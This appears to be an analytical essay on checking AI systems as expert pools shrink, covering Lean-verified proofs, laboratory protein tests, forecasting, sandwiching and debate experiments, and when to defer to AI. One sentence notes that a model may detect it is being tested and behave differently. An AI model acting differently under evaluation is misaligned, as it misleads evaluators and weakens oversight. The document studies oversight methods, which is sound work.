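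Some industries require a minimum amount of practice instead of waiting for skills to decline. US rules require an airline pilot to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, and one who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Gan and Gan propose similar rules for people who check AI, with a minimum amount of unaided checking and regular tests. Such a rule would be easy to apply to a grader who works on a benchmark every month, but harder to apply to a virologist whom an evaluator calls twice a year, because the virologist would have to get most of the practice in their ordinary job.

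## Checks that need fewer experts, and whether AI is still easier to check

Rules that require people to practice without AI keep them able to check it. Evaluators can also look for checks that need fewer experts. A computer can verify some proofs, an instrument can show whether a designed protein works, and many forecasts can be checked once the outcome is known. Experts still have work to do in all these cases, but often much less.

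### Proofs that a computer checks

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof appeared on 18 October, and a version in Lean was ready the next day (张, 2026, *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*). Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs in very small steps, and a program confirms that each step follows from the ones before it. This check doesn't depend on knowledge of the field or on who wrote the proof.

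Earlier in the year, OpenAI had depended on mathematicians to check its models' proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions*, which presented its attempts at the First Proof problems, acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In May, one of its models disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had a group of outside mathematicians check the argument, and they also wrote a companion paper explaining it.

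Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file. Someone still has to check that this statement matches what mathematicians meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, gives an example from Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The obvious way to write this in Lean produces a false statement, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

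Nobody could prove that version, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a theorem's conditions can never all hold, as in a theorem about even prime numbers greater than two, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will accept the proof.

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare the two statements quickly, but some statements depend on many definitions. The AI company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof takes up tens of thousands of pages. The file containing the statement depends on more than 250,000 lines of code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. At 100 lines an hour, one person could read those in 56 hours, a tiny fraction of the time needed to referee the proof. When Buzzard wrote his post, though, he had not met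 anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers on 6 October shows how much of this work can pile up. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Xena counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code and reports that for about 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. An evaluator who counted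 every paper with Lean code as verified would have counted too many.

Running the check can also take a powerful computer. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has had a soundness bug, which could let it accept a false proof. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results verified in Lean but regards this as basically an appeal to authority, because he has not convinced himself that they are true. That is fair, but a Lean check, unlike a referee's opinion, can be repeated by anyone with a large enough computer.

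The time needed to produce formal proofs has fallen quickly. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in September, and that in November the company said it could do the same in 30 hours. As recently as May, a Meta paper that claimed to formalise 26 textbooks contained many errors. Experts in formalisation, of whom there are few, found the difference between the two efforts.

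Understanding a result takes much more expert time than confirming it. In October, OpenAI also disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly computers must solve certain logic problems. Hundreds of papers rely on it. Three computer scientists, two of whom had helped propose the hypothesis, agreed to lead a team to examine and explain the proof. They wrote that their participation did not certify the result and that other people had to be able to reconstruct and question it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data". An evaluator who only wants to know whether a model can prove hard theorems can skip this work, but it is necessary for judging whether the theorems are important.

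### Laboratory results

A laboratory can make a protein and measure whether it binds to its target, even when experts disagree about whether the design looks promising. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported evidence of binding for all five targets in such a test. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the numbers. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, and specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to make. Of the 322 designs sent to the laboratory, 35 bound to their targets (10.9%, with a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points).

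Success was much more common when the models only had to rewrite parts of antibodies that already worked. Of 182 redesigned sequences for nanobodies (small antibodies), 128 bound (70%), and 179 of 272 fragments from therapeutic antibodies kept their ability to bind (66%). A success rate is therefore of little use until someone who knows the field judges how hard the task was.

凤凰网 compares the 10.9% with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The two figures come from separate experiments, so differences in the targets or what counted as binding could explain some of the gap. Specialised models also supplied the sequences for GPT-6.2's designs, so the 10.9% is a result for GPT-6.2 and those models together.

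Experts have to choose the targets, decide how strongly a protein must bind to count as a success, and include controls, because a protein that sticks to everything would otherwise pass. They also have to judge how much binding matters, since most proteins that bind to a target never become medicines. But they don't need to know in advance which designs will work, which is a big advantage over an answer key when models are better than people at the task.

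The main drawback is the number of experiments. An evaluator would need to test about 1,100 designs from each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 11% and 15%. Computer simulations are cheaper. On MotifBench, which scores designs by simulation, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the main criteria, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. But only laboratory tests can show whether those proteins behave as predicted.

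### Forecasts

Evaluators don't need an answer key when they ask a forecasting question, because nobody knows the answer yet. Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting contests for people and machines, scores each predicted probability once the outcome is known. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first time an AI had won.

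Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025, they had led by 20 points.

Flawed answer keys or questions leaking into training data are unlikely to explain these results. People still have to write questions with clear answers and settle disputes about what happened, but this takes careful reading more than specialist knowledge.

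A reliable comparison needs many questions. One common measure, the Brier score, is

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first forecaster's score will be better by only 0.01 on average, and luck on any single question is much larger than that. It would take about 660 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

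Metaculus can collect hundreds of questions about the next few months, but nobody can do the same for the 2040s, or for wars between nuclear powers, which are too rare. Forecasts also don't cover advice well. If a patient recovers after taking the drug a model recommended, nobody knows whether another drug would have worked sooner.

### Non-experts with AI help

Where there is no proof to check and no outcome to wait for, evaluators might use non-experts helped by an AI model. *Sandwiching* tests whether this works. Researchers choose a task on which the model knows more than the non-experts but less than specialists, hence the name. The non-experts use the model to answer questions, and the researchers score their answers against the specialists'. If the scores are good, the same method might help people supervise models on tasks where no specialist is available.

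A simple measure of success is the share of the gap in accuracy that the help closes:

(non-experts with AI − non-experts alone) / (experts − non-experts alone).

On GPQA, skilled non-experts scored 34% and experts scored 65%, a gap of 31 points. If non-experts scored 55% with a model's help, they would close 21 of those points, or 68% of the gap.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) reported an early test in which people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did better on exam questions than either they or the assistant did alone. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two models argued for opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges had not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. But they could see which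 quotations from the story were genuine, and people judging professional disputes rarely have evidence verified for them in this way.

The biology tests by Zhang and colleagues had much the same structure, and novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four. But the novices were not usefully supervising the models, since they would often have scored higher by copying the models' answers.

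That result shows why sandwiching gets harder as models improve. The specialists are supposed to know more than the model, but in many fields they no longer do on questions with short answers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites a large review of experiments in which people and AI working together often did worse than the better of the two alone. Most of those experiments used older and simpler AI, and their results varied widely.

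The answers used for scoring can also be unreliable, as in Baltay and colleagues' study of knee X-rays. So sandwiching can reduce how often evaluators need experts, but evaluators still need some very good experts to find out whether the method works in a given field. Nobody has shown that success in a field with plenty of experts carries over to a field with very few.

### Keeping people in reserve

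Evaluators can also pay to keep experts available or to preserve some of their knowledge. The illustrative costs in the table assume 14 specialists at $150 an hour. Gan and Gan's formula gives 14 as the reserve for a programme that needs ten.

| Measure | Example | Yearly cost | Evidence | What nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided practice | Four hours a month each | $101,000 | Rules for pilots and reactor operators; studies of skill in aviation | How much practice a scientist or lawyer needs |
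| Paid panel | Two weeks of reviewing each | $168,000 | Many evaluations have recruited experts for pay | Whether a standing panel keeps people in a shrinking field |
| Private items | 200 new items, ten hours each | $300,000 | No clear benefit in a study with four private benchmarks | How much longer private items last |
| Recorded reasoning | One extra hour on each of those items | $30,000 | Experts' written standards and labels improved Forum AI's model grader | Whether newcomers can judge new cases from the records |

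Practice without AI reduces output less if people can do it as part of their jobs. Suppose AI lets a radiologist read 50% more scans an hour. Working without it for a tenth of the time would reduce the radiologist's output by 0.1 × (1 − 1/1.5), or 3.3%. Automation mainly weakened pilots' ability to diagnose failures, so the practice should include difficult cases where something has gone wrong. A weekly hour of routine scans might not maintain the ability to handle those cases.

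Paying a panel of experts mainly makes them more willing to take part. Developers in METR's study were reluctant to work without AI at $50 an hour, and some might have agreed for $150. Pay does not make experts more skilled, so the evaluator would still need to test the panel with planted errors. Two weeks of paid reviewing a year is probably too little to persuade a young virologist to stay in virology. A grant for ordinary research might do more to maintain the supply of experts, but it would cost far more.

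Keeping questions private stops models from memorising them, but it also stops outsiders from checking the answers. FutureHouse and Zhai et al. could find errors in Humanity's Last Exam, with some help from AI tools, because its questions were public. A private benchmark with errors in its answer key could mislead people for years. The evaluator could let a few outside experts check the questions and answers in confidence, though this again takes experts' time.

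Recording their reasoning takes experts little extra work because they have just done the thinking. Auditors of Humanity's Last Exam could later check its written solutions as well as its answers. But if Ahmad Al-Dahle is right that experts cannot write down all of their judgment, the records will be least useful for unfamiliar cases. Researchers could test this while the experts are still available by giving trainees the records from one set of cases, having them judge a new set, and comparing their verdicts with the experts'.

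### Is AI easier to check than experts?

People have never been able to check experts very thoroughly either. One could argue that having fewer experts matters less than it seems, because AI is easier to check than the expert community it would partly replace.

There are good reasons to think AI is easier to check than human experts. An evaluator can give a model 5,000 questions in a day and, if it gets 80% right, know its accuracy to within about 1.1 percentage points. For an expert who answers 50 questions and gets the same score, the margin is about 11 points. The evaluator can also ask the model the same question twice, changing only the patient's sex, to see whether the advice changes, whereas a doctor would remember the first version. And the evaluator can freeze a model so that the one in use next year is the one that passed the test, provided the developer keeps it available, while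 a community of experts changes as people join, leave and change their minds.

Expert communities also miss errors. Quanta Magazine reports that Axiom says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, about two per paper, while formalising the classification of finite simple groups. The errors were minor and correctable, but they had survived in a field where people take unusual care over correctness.

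Some of these advantages are smaller than they look. Running a model 100 times shows how consistent it is, but a model can be consistently wrong. All copies of a model share its blind spots, whereas experts who trained in different places make at least some different mistakes. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

The most serious objection concerns the tests themselves. The 5,000 questions have an answer key, and if experts wrote it, the model's score shows only how often it agrees with them. Suppose the experts were right on 85% of a set of yes-or-no questions. A model that is right on 95%, with errors unrelated to theirs, would agree with the key on

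0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.815, or 81.5%

of the questions. A model that had learned to copy the experts, mistakes included, would score 100% while being right on only 85%. The test would rank the worse model first. To discover this, someone competent would have to examine the questions on which the better model and the key disagree.

Human experts are also judged by other experts. Doctors write the exams that new doctors take, and scientists referee one another's papers, so the circularity is not a special defect of AI. But a working community keeps revising its opinions. Its members have rival theories, and a young scientist can make a reputation by showing that an older one was wrong. An answer key records what some of those people thought at one time, and nobody corrects it if the arguments stop.

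A better reply is that proofs and outcomes do not depend on expert opinion in this way. If a model designs more proteins that bind, it is better at designing them, even if every biologist dislikes the designs. This reply works wherever such checks exist, and evaluators can use the same checks on human experts.

Stored answer keys are a more temporary solution, because they stop separating the best models once scores get too high. An old benchmark can still serve as a minimum standard. If a new version of a model scores 70% where its predecessor scored 95%, people can tell that something has gone wrong without asking an expert.

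### How a novice can judge an expert

Philosophers studied a version of this problem before capable AI models existed. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, without knowing enough to assess their claims directly. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what others say about their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

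Goldman found track records especially promising, because some claims become easier to check with time. In his example, an astronomer predicts an eclipse, and a novice who cannot follow the calculation can still go to the right place on the day and look at the sky. Goldman calls a claim *esoteric* if only experts can judge whether it is true and *exoteric* if novices can too. The eclipse prediction changes from esoteric to exoteric when the day arrives. An astronomer with many correct predictions has earned some trust on questions the novice can never check.

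A track record is quicker to build for an AI than for a human specialist. A model can make hundreds of forecasts in a summer, while a specialist might make a few dozen testable predictions in a career. Formal proof relies even less on experts, because it lets someone who cannot follow an argument confirm that it is valid.

The other four kinds of evidence are less helpful. A fluent model can argue well for a wrong answer, and a novice may not see the flaw. Agreement counts for little if the sources are not independent. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds nothing to the guru's own word. Agreement among copies of a single model, or among experts who all consult it, has much the same problem. What others say about a model's expertise is mostly based on benchmark scores, which also rely on experts. A model has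 no career interests to protect, but the company selling it has an interest in a high score.

A track record also applies only to the kinds of question it is based on. A model that has forecast elections well for two years may be poor at forecasting the effects of a new drug. Deciding whether two kinds of question are alike often takes knowledge of both.

### When to defer to AI

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) asks what people should do once an AI system has a better record than the experts. On one view, which Lange calls AI preemptionism, people should replace their own reasons with the system's answer. For example, suppose a system is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and an expert on 85%, with independent errors. They disagree on 18.5% of questions, and the system is right in 77% of those disagreements. An expert who overrules the system whenever they disagree will be right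 85% of the time, compared with 95% if they always accept its answer.

Lange thinks this goes too far. A system with an excellent record can look infallible, so people may assume that it has already considered what they know. The system also shows few of the signs that make people doubt a human expert, such as hesitation. And a doctor who replaces their own reasoning with an unexplained verdict no longer has any reasons.

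Under Lange's alternative, people defer to the system by default, except when the question is outside the field where it has proved itself, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable person or system disagrees, or the user knows something relevant that the system has probably not considered. A layperson could notice some of these exceptions, such as two good models giving different answers, but noticing others usually takes an expert. For example, only someone who understands pharmacology is likely to realise that a patient's herbal remedy matters and that the model has ignored it.

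In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about human oversight, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. An overseer has to understand enough to recognise when to act and have enough control to do so. Without both, they warn, oversight can create an illusion of human control.

The expert also has to be good at telling the system's mistakes from its correct answers. Suppose an expert catches half the errors made by the earlier system, which is right 95% of the time. If the expert also wrongly overrules 1% of its correct answers, accuracy rises to 96.6%. If the expert wrongly overrules 5% of them, accuracy falls to 92.8%, and the hospital would do better without the expert. The break-even rate for wrongly overruling correct answers is 2.6%. As systems improve, there are fewer errors to catch, so experts have to get better at telling errors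 from correct answers to improve accuracy at all. A general loss of skill could therefore turn a useful check into a harmful one, even if the procedure stayed the same.

Lange argues that this kind of deference would help experts keep their skills, because they would have to watch for reasons not to defer. That is plausible, but Lange offers no data for it. If such a reason arises in 2% of cases, an expert who sees 1,000 cases a year will decline to defer in only 20. Experts would probably keep their skills better if they wrote down their own answers before seeing the system's, at least for a sample of cases. This takes time, so employers will be tempted to drop the practice as the system's record improves.

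Lange also thought that few AI systems met the conditions for this kind of trust. Models have become far more accurate since 2025, but accuracy alone does not meet Lange's conditions, which also include continuing checks on reliability and ways for users to notice when a system is outside its field.

### Which fields each side is right about

Whether AI is easier to check than experts depends mostly on what a field offers besides expert opinion.

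| Field | Check that does not rely on expert opinion | Is AI easier to check? |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Formal proof | Yes, once someone has confirmed the statement |
| Software and attacks on simulated networks | Running the code or the attack | Yes, for whether it works; less so for hidden faults |
| Protein design | Laboratory measurement | Yes, for the property the laboratory measures |
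| Short-term forecasting | The event | Yes, with enough questions |
| Medicine | Biopsies, survival and other later results | Partly |
| Law, history and policy advice | Very little | No |
| Help with biological or nuclear weapons | Almost none that is safe and lawful | No |

In medicine, how easily AI can be checked depends on the task. A later biopsy can show whether a growth on a scan was cancer, so a hospital can build up a track record for an imaging model without asking radiologists to vote. Lange considers narrow imaging systems among the closest to deserving deference. A treatment plan is harder to judge because patients differ, results take years, and nobody can see how the same patient would have done on another plan. Randomised trials can compare a model's plans with doctors' plans, but they are so slow that the model may be out of date by the end.

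In law, evaluators can score a lawyer's forecast against a court's ruling, but that ruling is itself an expert's judgment. Most contracts never lead to a lawsuit, so how well they protect the client may never be tested. The objection about circular tests applies fully here, because without lawyers who can read a contract unaided, a high score would show only that a model agrees with past lawyers.

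Tests of whether a model can help someone make weapons have the weakest independent checks and some of the smallest pools of experts. Evaluators cannot test a model's instructions for making a dangerous virus by having someone follow them. They can use harmless stand-ins, as the trial with 153 novices did, but a specialist has to judge how closely the stand-in resembles the real task.
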